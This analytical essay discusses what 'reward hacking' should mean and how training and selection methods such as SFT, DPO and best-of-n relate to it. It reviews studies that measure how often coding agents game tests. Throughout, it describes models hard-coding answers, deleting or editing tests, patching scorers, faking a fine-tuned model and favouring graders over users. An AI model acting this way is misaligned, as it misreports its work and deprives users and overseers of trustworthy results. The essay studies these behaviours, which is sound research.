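The goblins also show that a definition by cause can be awkward to apply. According to Rogero, OpenAI fine-tuned further models on the resulting outputs, and those models picked up the same fixation. A later model could therefore have learned the habit by imitating one that learned it through reward. The three-part definition refers to the reward used to train the particular model, so the later model's behaviour perhaps doesn't count as exploiting a reward, even though a faulty reward originally caused it.

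*Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites experiments in which models came to game tasks even though no faulty reward had reinforced that behaviour. It also repeats a speculation that accurate rewards taught leading models to persist, and that this persistence led them to cheat when a task was too hard.

This matters in practice because different causes need different fixes. If an agent hard-codes because training rewarded hard-coding, the developer can fix the tests in the training environments. If it hard-codes because it has become too determined to look successful, the tests may already be fine. In that case, the post suggests making the model more willing to admit failure.

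It recommends reserving "reward hacking" for exploiting a misspecified reward and calling the other behaviour "task gaming". One reason it gives is that the narrow sense better matches the definitions in the literature. This is only partly true, since most of the older definitions don't require a training reward. Where they involve an optimiser, it optimises the measure that goes wrong, which fits Byrnes's question better than it fits a rule about reinforcement learning.

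Byrnes's critic also looked at the history and, on a second reading, found Krakovna's published examples consistent with both definitions. The critic added that Krakovna's list now includes cheating in evaluations. In one such entry, METR asked o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the program copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights so that the copy would look fine-tuned. The critic didn't consider these entries decisive, since the use of a term can change, and agreed that most of the historical discussion concerned systems that were literally getting a high reward.

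### One transcript, two labels

The critic had a further objection, which doesn't depend on history. In the critic's example, you build a practice environment for a friend who trains models, and you write a scoring function to stand in for your goal. The friend runs a model in the environment, and it does something that scores well but that you plainly didn't want. The critic argued that it would be strange to have to ask whether the friend used the score for training before you could say whether the model had gamed the specification. The term should be usable even if nobody ever intended to train on that score.

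This is a good argument for having a word that describes behaviour alone, but a weaker one for making "reward hacking" that word. Many useful terms depend on a cause that isn't visible in the thing itself. A doctor can see that a patient is vomiting but needs to know what the patient ate before calling it food poisoning. This isn't a defect in the term "food poisoning", because English has a separate word for vomiting.

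The example also doesn't address Byrnes's own question. The friend's environment has a scoring function whether or not the friend trains on it, so the behaviour does well on an objective either way. The argument counts against the view that the term applies only if the weights changed, but it doesn't help with case B, where nobody wrote a scoring function.

Timing also complicates the definition. Suppose the friend does train on the transcript. The update makes the model more likely to hard-code next time, but it can't explain why the model hard-coded this time, because it came afterwards. Likewise, the first hack in a training run exploits a faulty reward but isn't a result of training on it. By the thousandth hack, the model may be hard-coding largely because earlier hacks were rewarded. "Behaviour that a training reward reinforced" covers both cases, and a developer may care about the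 difference. Someone deciding whether to stop a training run needs to know what behaviour the reward will reinforce next, while someone working out why a released model deletes tests needs to know what behaviour earlier rewards reinforced.

A better argument for the broad side is that a definition shouldn't settle a question researchers are still investigating. In a post, Kei suspects that reinforcement learning is behind much of the recent cheating, and asks whether it would teach models to cheat even with perfect reward signals or only if some cheating were rewarded during training. Kei proposes comparing reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) with the models they were built from. To do this, researchers need a description of the behaviour that they can apply to both models before they know its cause. If reward hacking requires a training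 reward by definition, the claim that training rewards cause it is trivially true.

METR's comparison of models with people also needs a behavioural definition of the term. METR had paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one instance in which a person did the kind of thing it had seen models do. If the term covered only behaviour that a reward reinforced during a model's training, it couldn't apply to people, and the comparison would be meaningless. Yet the comparison is informative, because it suggests that an incentive to score highly doesn't by itself produce the behaviour in everyone who understands the task.

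Both arguments would work equally well with "task gaming" in place of "reward hacking". They show that researchers need a term that doesn't imply a cause. Those who favour the narrow definition already agree, and object only to using a term with "reward" in it.

### METR's footnote

METR uses the broad sense of "reward hacking" in its title and throughout its text. It explains in a footnote that it is following the common practice of using the term for any way in which models cheat on tasks. It adds that the model receives no reward corresponding to its scores on METR's evaluations. METR instead takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training to get higher reward, and that the habit carried over because the evaluations presumably resemble the training environments.

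In the reminder, METR concedes the narrow side's main point. It then makes a claim about the cause, which its observations can't establish on their own because METR saw how o3 behaved but not how it was trained. The discussion under *Confusion around the term reward hacking* welcomes the footnote but raises this objection, and suggests that o3 may instead have learned persistence from accurate rewards. METR's explanation is still a reasonable guess, particularly because developers have reported such cheating in their own training runs.

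A guess about training also influenced what METR counted as reward hacking. In one task, the agent had to build a program for solving coding contest problems. It often assumed that the answers were stored where it could access them, and tried to write code to read them. There were no stored answers, so this could hardly have raised its score. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because reward hacking in training might have instilled the behaviour, though it acknowledged that it wasn't clear that looking for nonexistent answers is cheating.

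In another task, the instructions allowed only a small set of operations. Models often used forbidden ones, and the scoring program often failed to detect this and gave them very high scores. METR left this task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule as a way of getting reward or had just forgotten the instructions.

The broad definition would reverse both classifications. Looking for absent answers doesn't raise the proxy score, so it shouldn't count as reward hacking, while using forbidden operations should count because it scores well on the proxy and violates the instructions. METR had adopted a convention under which the cause doesn't matter, but it decided unclear cases by considering what training might have taught the model. This is understandable, since most readers want to know the cause, but it suggests that the broad sense is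 harder to apply consistently than its definition implies.

People also use the term for attempts that fail. METR reports that many of o3's attempts at reward hacking in its research tasks failed, but it counted them anyway. An agent that tries to overwrite a read-only test file gains nothing on the proxy, so neither the narrow nor the broad definition strictly covers the attempt. Most people would still want to count it, because we can learn as much about the model from it as from a successful attempt.

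### If a model treats the reward as its task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* says that the two phenomena it distinguishes can overlap in a model that seeks reward. If the model can work out how training assigns rewards, getting reward becomes one of its tasks, and exploiting a faulty reward becomes a way of cheating at that task. For example, the model might flatter a rater because flattery is an easy way to get a high score. This task doesn't come from the prompt, but the post acknowledges that the difference may not matter.

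OpenAI quotes a model's written reasoning from a test environment, in which the model talks about maximising "final reward", wanting to pass, and caring only for its grade in that conversation. OpenAI notes that the model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably, so its reasoning does little to show whether it is thinking of a training reward or an evaluation score.

In March 2026 the post's writer knew of nobody who had observed a reward seeker. Later evidence makes it harder to be confident that nobody has. Rogero describes a July 2026 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 with assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm preferred, then observed what it did when these preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This suggests that o3 can act on its beliefs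 about a grader. It does not show that o3 wants reward for its own sake, or that a wish for reward explains ordinary cases in which a model deletes a test.

Even in the narrow sense, reward hacking could come from a model that pursues reward or from one that has merely kept the habits that reward gave it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* coins the terms "flexible reward-pursuit" and "reward-instilled reflexes" for these. Either could lead an agent to hard-code the median function, so we can't tell which is responsible just from knowing that a training reward reinforced the behaviour.

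### Usage in 2026

The companies have mostly kept using the term for behaviour. The abstract of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "investigations of reward hacking" as part of the alignment assessment, alongside sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. For Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, the third-party summary *Reward Hacking* reports that Anthropic measured reward hacking on dedicated evaluations, separate from its training environments. Some of these were coding problems that are impossible to solve. Any apparent success on them must be a trick, so the evaluator can recognise the behaviour without knowing anything about the training. The test is well designed for detecting task gaming, but evaluators can't use it to determine whether a reward taught the model to do it.

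Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 has no section named after reward hacking. Its headings include "misleading users", "uncritically reporting flawed results" and "lazy investigation", which describe the model's behaviour in everyday words. This may only reflect how Anthropic chose to organise a long document, but it shows that a company can report such behaviour without a heading that suggests a cause.

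Anthropic had used the term more broadly still in its launch post for Claude Opus 4.5. The post, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, described a benchmark that marked the model's answer as a failure because the model found an unexpected way to help a customer whose request conflicted with a policy. Anthropic presented this as creative problem solving, but added that in other contexts, getting round intended constraints could count as reward hacking, where models "game" rules or objectives. This description adds rules, which a model can break or evade without doing well on any measure. In this case, the only measure in use was the benchmark, which the model had failed. This sense of "reward hacking" is broader than any Kei defended, because it requires neither a reward nor a good score.

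Rogero states the broad position most directly, writing that reinforcement learning "is not necessary for reward hacking" because such hacking can occur wherever one measure stands in for another. His example is models trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. They partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

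This example is a weaker challenge to Byrnes than it may seem, because the training labels did favour the shortcut, so there was an objective on which the models scored highly. The X-rays are a reason not to tie the term to reinforcement learning, but they don't change the case of the deleted test. They also raise the same difficulty as the mushroom classifier, because many ordinary failures to generalise look like this.

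Writers outside the companies also switch between senses of the term, sometimes without saying so. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, gives reward hacking as one reason that benchmark scores fail to predict real-world usefulness. His first example is an OpenAI paper, which he cites for models that do well on coding benchmarks by bypassing the unit tests. The OpenAI researchers saw this during training, when passing the tests earned a reward, whereas a benchmark normally gives the model no reward. Reiter's general point still holds, because a bypassed test is a poor guide to ability in either setting.

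The two settings are worth studying together. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes testing whether "canaries", evaluation problems that are deliberately easy to hack, can reveal when a model in training is starting to hack its reward. A model's score on the canaries would then be evidence about its training. Interpreting that evidence, and recognising false alarms, requires distinguishing the act of hacking a canary from the training reward that may have reinforced it.

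### What else to call it

Of the replacements Byrnes suggested, "cheating" is the plainest, and NIST already uses it for evaluations. But people usually take cheating to involve knowingly breaking a rule. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks matched the user's intention, it answered no every time, but on some other tasks it reliably maintained that its actions did match. NIST sets the model's understanding aside because it cares about whether a test result holds up outside the test, and about fairness to models that keep to the intent of the instructions. That works for an evaluation, where somebody designed the task with an intent, but the intent behind a user's half-finished project may be harder to identify. The "lying" in Byrnes's fuller phrase, "lying and cheating", is also a poor description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special cases, which the model often labelled in comments.

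"Loophole-finding" sounds more neutral. It suits a hard-coded function, or the evolved repair that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list. It fits deleting the test poorly, because that doesn't exploit a loophole. The term also covers behaviour that people welcome, such as finding a legitimate way round an awkward policy.

Another of his suggestions was "ruthless consequentialist behavior", in which he used "behavior" to avoid implying intention. But "ruthless" and "consequentialist" both suggest a system that picks actions for their results and disregards everything else. This may be a fair description of some agents, but it doesn't fit a model that writes an empty test because it has seen many empty tests.

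Byrnes's last and longest option was to say that the model is generalizing from a training process that rewarded cheating and loophole-finding. He pointed out that this includes a hypothesis that the models wouldn't be cheating now if they had never had the chance to cheat successfully in training. He thought the hypothesis might or might not be true, and wanted people to state it openly instead of insinuating it. The wording is far too long to serve as a name for the behaviour, and outsiders rarely know enough about the training to use it. In a report, though, it is clearer than "reward hacking" because readers can see the claim and ask for the evidence.

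The critic proposed "deceptive instruction following", but immediately noticed that it ascribes an intention to the model. The term also excludes agents that cheat openly. By the end of the exchange, the critic was inclined to use "specification gaming" for gaming an evaluation, whether during training or afterwards, and to keep "reward hacking" more for training. This brought the critic considerably closer to Byrnes, whose complaint was that many people use the term broadly.

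"Specification gaming" has problems too. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses it interchangeably with "reward hacking" and says that it generally has the same problems. And if the prompt says not to cheat, a model that cheats is gaming its specification only if we count the scoring function as the specification and ignore the prompt. Another candidate is "over-optimization", which Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* uses in its title. It names something that happens in training, so it has the same defect as "reward hacking" when nobody knows how the model was trained.

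"Task gaming" is the best of these terms. It doesn't mention reward, and it applies to a model's behaviour in training, in an evaluation and in a user's project. However, "gaming" suggests that the model knows what it is doing, and the post itself describes the proxy in task gaming as a measure that the model is aware of. GPT-5.4's mailbox test, which missed a gutted function because it checked only the easy case, shows no sign of such awareness and is better called a weak test. A trivial test is harder to classify, because it can come from an attempt to satisfy the user with little effort or from a habit of imitation, and the code looks the same either way. If "task gaming" is to describe behaviour alone, it has to cover both cases.

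One can also describe the behaviour without a label. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* tries to sort examples under the proposed terms, finds the definitions unclear, and wonders whether the distinction is a natural one. A reply suggests drawing the causal chain and saying where the model intervenes on it. In reinforcement learning on tests, the agent's code and the test files determine the test results, the results determine a reward, and the reward changes the weights. An agent that hard-codes the median function intervenes on the code, one that rewrites the expected value intervenes on the test file, and one that patches the scoring program intervenes on the step from results to reward. In case B the chain ends at the test results, and a description that stops there makes no claim about a reward.

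## Which kinds of training and selection count as optimising a reward?

Anyone who reserves the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that a training reward reinforced has to say which models had a training reward. Checking whether the developer used reinforcement learning is not enough, because some methods with other names make the same changes to the weights, and others search for high scores without changing the weights.

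### Imitation as a policy gradient

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning for a language model follows the policy gradient. For a given prompt, write π(*y*) for the probability that the model produces the output *y*. The average reward is *J* = E[*r*(*y*)], where E is the average over outputs that the model itself produces. The procedure moves the weights in the direction that raises *J* fastest, which is

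∇*J* = E[*r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)].

The term ∇log π(*y*) is the change in the weights that makes *y* more probable. In practice, the procedure samples an output, looks up its reward, and takes a step towards that output in proportion to the reward. A reward of 0 produces no step. (The version described earlier, which also pushes failing attempts down, first subtracts the average reward.)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises log π(*y*\*), the log-probability that the model gives to a supplied demonstration *y*\*. Its step is ∇log π(*y*\*), which is the policy gradient step for a sampled output with a reward of 1. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) both describe SFT as a policy gradient on outputs from another source, with the gradient's multiplier fixed at 1.

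However, the source of the outputs matters, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce an output before it can get a reward for it. Suppose a model writes one particular hard-coded median function in 1 of 100 attempts, and only this function earns a reward of 1. The policy gradient then pushes towards it about once in every 100 samples. Imitating a demonstration of the function pushes towards it every time the demonstration comes up, so the average push is 100 times as large. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive this factor, 1/π(*y*\*), for the general case in *On the Generalization of SFT*, and stress that they treat the comparison with reinforcement learning only as "a theoretical lens".

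Wu and colleagues cancelled the factor by multiplying the training loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token. A small Qwen model trained this way gained an average of 15.66 points over five maths benchmarks, compared with 2.09 points from ordinary SFT. Their result shows that two procedures can take the same step on a given output and still produce quite different models, though they weren't studying cheating.

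### Keeping only the attempts that pass

This difference goes away if the demonstrations are fresh samples from the model itself. Suppose a model attempts the median task 1,000 times. It writes a correct function 10 times, hard-codes the answers 20 times and fails the tests 970 times. The developer keeps the 30 passing attempts and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. Each passing attempt produces a step with a multiplier of 1, and discarding a failing attempt is the same as multiplying its step by 0. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing would use the same multipliers.

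*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers and is then fine-tuned on the reasoning that led to correct answers, with the process repeated several times. The paper calls this an approximation to a policy gradient objective, because STaR takes the model's most likely output instead of a random sample and makes several updates on the same batch. After the first update, the stored outputs no longer come from the current model. *RL-STaR* (2024) goes further and argues that the training dynamics of STaR and policy gradient methods "differ fundamentally". The equivalence is therefore exact for one step on fresh samples, but only approximate for a whole training run.

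Researchers disagree about what to call this method. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe it as arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. They used it to train a Qwen maths model, which averaged 52.3% on three benchmarks. A variant that corrects for reused samples reached 56.1%, close to the 56.3% from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that also learns from failed attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented in its field, and notes that it has the same loss function as ordinary instruction tuning. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, uses "SFT" for repeated rounds of fine-tuning on recordings that passed verification, and reserves "reinforcement learning" for a later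 stage. The label "SFT" in a model's documentation therefore doesn't show whether tests were used to select the training examples.

In the median example, 20 of the 30 programs that the developer keeps are hard-coded. A model that learned to reproduce this mixture perfectly would hard-code two thirds of its attempts, up from 2%, and write a correct function in the other third, up from 1%. The filter treats both kinds of pass alike, so both become about 33 times as common and replace the failures. The developer, who sees only the test results, would see the pass rate rise from 3% to 100%.

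The result is worse when the model can't solve a task honestly, because only cheats pass the filter. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* warns that training data filtered with imperfect tests may contain wrong solutions, and that models trained on feedback from these tests may learn to exploit them.

Developers can also use tests to select among a stronger model's attempts, then train a weaker model on the ones that pass. The weaker model may then learn shortcuts that it would rarely have found by itself. The Qwen team's SFT stage, which filtered examples by running the code, could be of either kind, depending on which model wrote the code. STaR falls in between, since each round retrains the original model on outputs from an improved version of itself.

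### A reward that nobody computes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, each marked with the one that a person preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise

E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets how heavily this counts against the reward. The best possible model for this objective has probabilities proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Solving for the reward gives

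*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when the two answers are to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into a standard model of human choice, in which a person prefers answer *w* to answer *l* with probability σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where σ is the logistic function. Training then needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the weights to lower

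−log σ(β log(π(*w*)/π_ref(*w*)) − β log(π(*l*)/π_ref(*l*))).

Suppose that a rater prefers a hard-coded median function that passes its tests to an honest attempt that fails them. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the hard-coded function and halves that of the honest attempt, their implicit rewards become about 0.07 (0.1 × log 2) and −0.07 respectively. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Nobody assigned a reward to either function, but one can calculate the implicit rewards afterwards by comparing the model before and after training.

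Rafailov and colleagues call direct preference optimisation (DPO) "RL-free" and also say that it implicitly optimises the same objective as earlier reinforcement learning methods. Both descriptions are accurate, so DPO counts as reward-based training if one goes by its objective, but not if one goes by its procedure. Either way, the rater's preference is a proxy for what the user wants. In the usual version of DPO, raters choose among answers written by the model itself before DPO training. Developers who reuse a public set of comparisons may instead be training on choices among other models' answers.

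### Selecting among samples

In case E, a user samples many programs from an imitation-only model and keeps one that passes the tests. Suppose the model has the same abilities as in the filtering example, so 1% of its samples pass honestly and 2% pass by hard-coding. The chance that at least one of 50 samples passes is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. If the user picks at random among the passing programs, the chance of picking a hard-coded one is two in three.

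| Outcome | One sample | 50 samples, keeping a random pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 1% | 26% |
| Hard-coded function | 2% | 52% |
| Nothing passes | 97% | 22% |

Taking more samples makes a pass more likely, but two in three passes are still hard-coded. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes the general point that resampling can't lower the probability that a passing solution is wrong. Across a collection of tasks, more attempts raise that probability, because the tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and false passes are more common on harder tasks. The paper's experiments on short programming problems gave each correct solution a value of 1 and applied various penalties to wrong ones that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero. In the median example, the user loses on average if the penalty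 for a hard-coded solution is more than half the value of a correct one.

Unit tests usually give a pass or a fail, so searching beyond the first output that passes gains nothing. Best-of-*n* selection more often uses a reward model to score all *n* outputs, then returns the one with the highest score. A larger pool can always contain an output with a higher score, which may be one that the reward model badly overrates.

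Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a proxy reward affects quality. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against these proxies with either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

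They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The gold score followed

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

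Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for a given improvement, so the two methods look quite different when plotted against *d*. They look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This is good evidence that searching hard for a high score can cause over-optimisation whether or not the weights change. But the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and the experiments gave a language model general instructions, so they can't be used to estimate how often coding agents would game tests.

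*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements of quality in place of a gold model, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Optimising harder therefore stops helping once *K* exceeds about log *M*, and raising this limit takes far more data because it grows only with the logarithm of *M*. The relation held for best-of-*n* and for another way of optimising against the proxy.

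Researchers who work on selection routinely call its failures reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the term for methods that only choose among outputs. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when selection becomes strong enough that the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for best-of-*n* and avoids it by scoring outputs more pessimistically. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds reward hacking in models that choose actions for robots. Drawing at random from the high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly.

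These scores never change any weights, so they aren't rewards in the strict sense. Calling them rewards is understandable when the scorer is a reward model, but harder to justify in case E, where the scorer is an ordinary set of unit tests.

### Optimising inside the prompt

Coding agents select in a similar way during an ordinary session when they keep revising their code until the tests pass. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing with a real fix and a 2% chance of passing by hard-coding, the first pass would be hard-coded two times in three, as in case E. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that has read its earlier failures may get closer to the real fix, or may give up on it and look for a shortcut.

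This partly answers Byrnes's question about what deleting a test scores highly on. If the agent stops when the remaining tests pass, passing them is a proxy that selects which of its attempts the user receives. This explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special cases, which typically came after several failed solutions, but not an agent that deletes the test as its first move, because nothing in that session had yet selected among its attempts.

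Researchers call such exploitation in-context reward hacking when feedback in the prompt drives it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues with showing that it can happen through feedback loops and repeated self-refinement, without any change to the model's weights. In self-refinement, a model revises its own answer in response to criticism or a score. If the judge providing the criticism rates confident explanations more highly, each revision can sound more confident without improving the code.

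Wahi extends the idea to prompts that a team saves and reuses. In one production system, a prompt change raised the share of outputs whose stated reasons satisfied a judging model from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. This is a single example from Wahi's own work, but it clearly shows that a score can rise without better performance on the task.

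A shortcut found in one conversation normally ends with that conversation, but one written into a shared prompt affects everyone who uses that prompt. The team can at least read the prompt and restore an earlier version. As Wahi points out, though, reading an instruction doesn't tell you how a model will respond to it, and a one-line change can have large effects.

### The classifier that recognised hospitals

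Best-of-*n* strongly supports Rogero's claim that reward hacking, at least in the broad sense, doesn't require reinforcement learning. His own example, the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals, is less convincing. Training in that 2018 study, by Zech and colleagues, adjusted the weights by comparing each prediction with its label, rather than by trying several of the model's answers and keeping those that scored well.

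The classifier's behaviour in that example is also called shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. This name fits the example better because it points to the data. To fix the classifier, one would collect scans in which the hospital doesn't predict the disease. A hard-coded median function is also right on the examples it was built around and wrong on others, but it was written by a language model. If that model learned only by imitation, its training never measured whether programs pass tests.

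If one applies Rogero's reasoning to imitation anyway, the measure is how well the model predicts text, which stands in for the goal of being useful. A model that has learned from public code to write empty tests does well on the measure and badly on the goal, so it would be reward hacking too, as would a model that repeats a common spelling mistake.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes in a footnote that one could attribute an implicit reward to any training process, including pretraining and SFT, and then call any undesired behaviour an exploitation of that reward. The post rejects this usage as unnatural and "unhelpfully broad", since people don't normally think of pretraining as having a faulty reward.

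However, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is a special case of a method for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They extracted such a reward for each token from models trained with SFT and used it for further reinforcement learning, which improved results on instruction-following benchmarks. The implicit reward is therefore more than a relabelling, because it carries information that developers can use.

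A reward that comes from the demonstrations still doesn't justify the broad reading, because it favours whatever they contain. If they contain tests that assert that true is true, a model that writes such tests has done exactly what the reward favours. Saying that it exploited a faulty reward adds nothing to saying that it was trained on bad examples.

The footnote's objection is weaker for SFT on a model's own passing attempts, because the developer runs a check that scores each attempt 0 or 1, and that check can be faulty like any other reward function. Counting only reinforcement learning as optimising a reward would wrongly exclude this method.

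### Two questions that separate the methods

It is more useful to ask whether a proxy was used to select among the model's own attempts, and whether training then updated the weights based on that selection.

| Method | Did a proxy select among the model's own attempts? | Did the result go into the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, or SFT on people's examples | No | There was no such selection |
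| SFT on another model's passing attempts | No, among the other model's | Yes |
| SFT on the model's own passing attempts | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes, if the answers were the model's own | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-*n*, including case E | Yes | No |
| Revising within a session until the tests pass | Yes | No |
| Optimising a saved prompt | Yes | No, into the prompt |

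Selection can turn a rare way of passing tests into a common one. In the median example, hard-coding made up 2% of attempts but 52% of the solutions that best-of-50 returned to the user, with no change to the model. Training a model to imitate people's code doesn't have this effect. The model can learn bad habits, but it shows them about as often as the examples do, and imitation doesn't select for code that exploits weaknesses in a particular set of tests.

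Whether the result was used to update the model's weights determines what a fix has to change. The user in case E can write better tests or go back to taking single samples, and the model will still hard-code 2% of the time. After fine-tuning on its own passing attempts, the model hard-codes two thirds of the time, even for a user who runs no tests. Better tests would catch the bad programs but wouldn't make the model write fewer of them.

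Knowing that a model "was not trained with reinforcement learning" isn't enough to answer either question. The model in case D has been through only pretraining and SFT, but it is a clear example of a model without a reward only if its developer didn't choose the SFT examples by testing the model's own code. If the developer did, a trivial test or hard-coded function that the model writes may have arisen in much the same way as the hard-coding in case A.

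## How often do models game tests, and does reinforcement learning raise the rate?

The 2% rate of hard-coding in the median example was an illustration. Measured rates for real models range from 0% to more than 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 alone has covered almost that whole range on one set of tasks. Much of the spread comes from how researchers build the tasks and what they count as cheating, so finding out whether reinforcement learning raises the rate requires looking at the methods first.

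### How a study decides that an agent cheated

One method is to give the agent tests that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software projects. A one-off alteration changes a single expected answer. For a function that computes medians, the altered test might expect 3 as the median of 3, 1 and 2, instead of 2. A conflicting alteration would keep the correct test and add the wrong one. The agent's instructions give the written description priority over the tests, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

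This spares them from judging each solution, but it relies on the tasks being truly impossible. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any alteration that the official fix or an empty change could pass, which removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions. When they hid the altered tests from the agents, a few attempts still passed, most of them apparently because the agent had written code flexible enough to handle unseen tests. The resulting rate also measures only how often an agent games tests when honest work can't succeed, which may be very different from how often it does so on an ordinary task.

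Held-out tests suit tasks that have honest solutions. *EvilGenie* hides 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flags any solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Some of the flagged solutions were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual input. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts also passed the hidden tests, because those tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Checking for changed test files produces false alarms too. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, deleted the test files on 3.4% of problems after its solution had passed, probably because it had learned to clean up files when it finished. The researchers therefore reviewed by hand whatever the automatic checks flagged.

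The measured rate depends on what counts as reward hacking. On the 145 *EvilGenie* problems with sound tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers 2.1% of the time. Another 20.7% of its solutions were heuristic, such as a program that solves the small cases properly and prints 0 for every large one, on the guess that 0 is usually right. *EvilGenie* classifies these solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because they could be seen as a best effort. Counting them would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%, but would raise the rate for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, only from 0.7% to 1.4%, so it would also widen the gap between the two agents.

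Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, avoid judging single solutions by measuring a gap. Their agents write 30 large programs, from a parser for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. Visible tests check each required feature separately, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. If *s*_visible and *s*_hidden are the shares of these tests that a program passes, the gap is

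Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden.

A hard-coded median function that passes both visible tests and fails all ten hidden ones has a gap of 1 between its visible and hidden pass rates. If an honest mistake makes a function fail just one of the hidden tests, the gap is 0.1, and Zhao and colleagues would count that as reward hacking too. They found some blatant cases, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. But they also found larger gaps for weaker models and longer programs, and honest mistakes would produce the same pattern.

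Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts a run as reward hacking if the agent hard-codes an answer or changes the test files, whether or not the solution it submits is correct. For example, an agent might write a correct median function and then change a faulty test so that it expects 2 instead of 3 as the median of 3, 1 and 2. Gomez's rule counts this as reward hacking, although many programmers would have done the same. The advantage of the rule is that two people who apply it to the same log should nearly always agree.

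NIST's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) divides cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, for example by downloading a newer version of a project in which the bug is already fixed. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the assertions in a test. The two need different remedies, because cutting off internet access prevents the download but not the edit to the test. According to NIST's *Background*, models did about 15% worse when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

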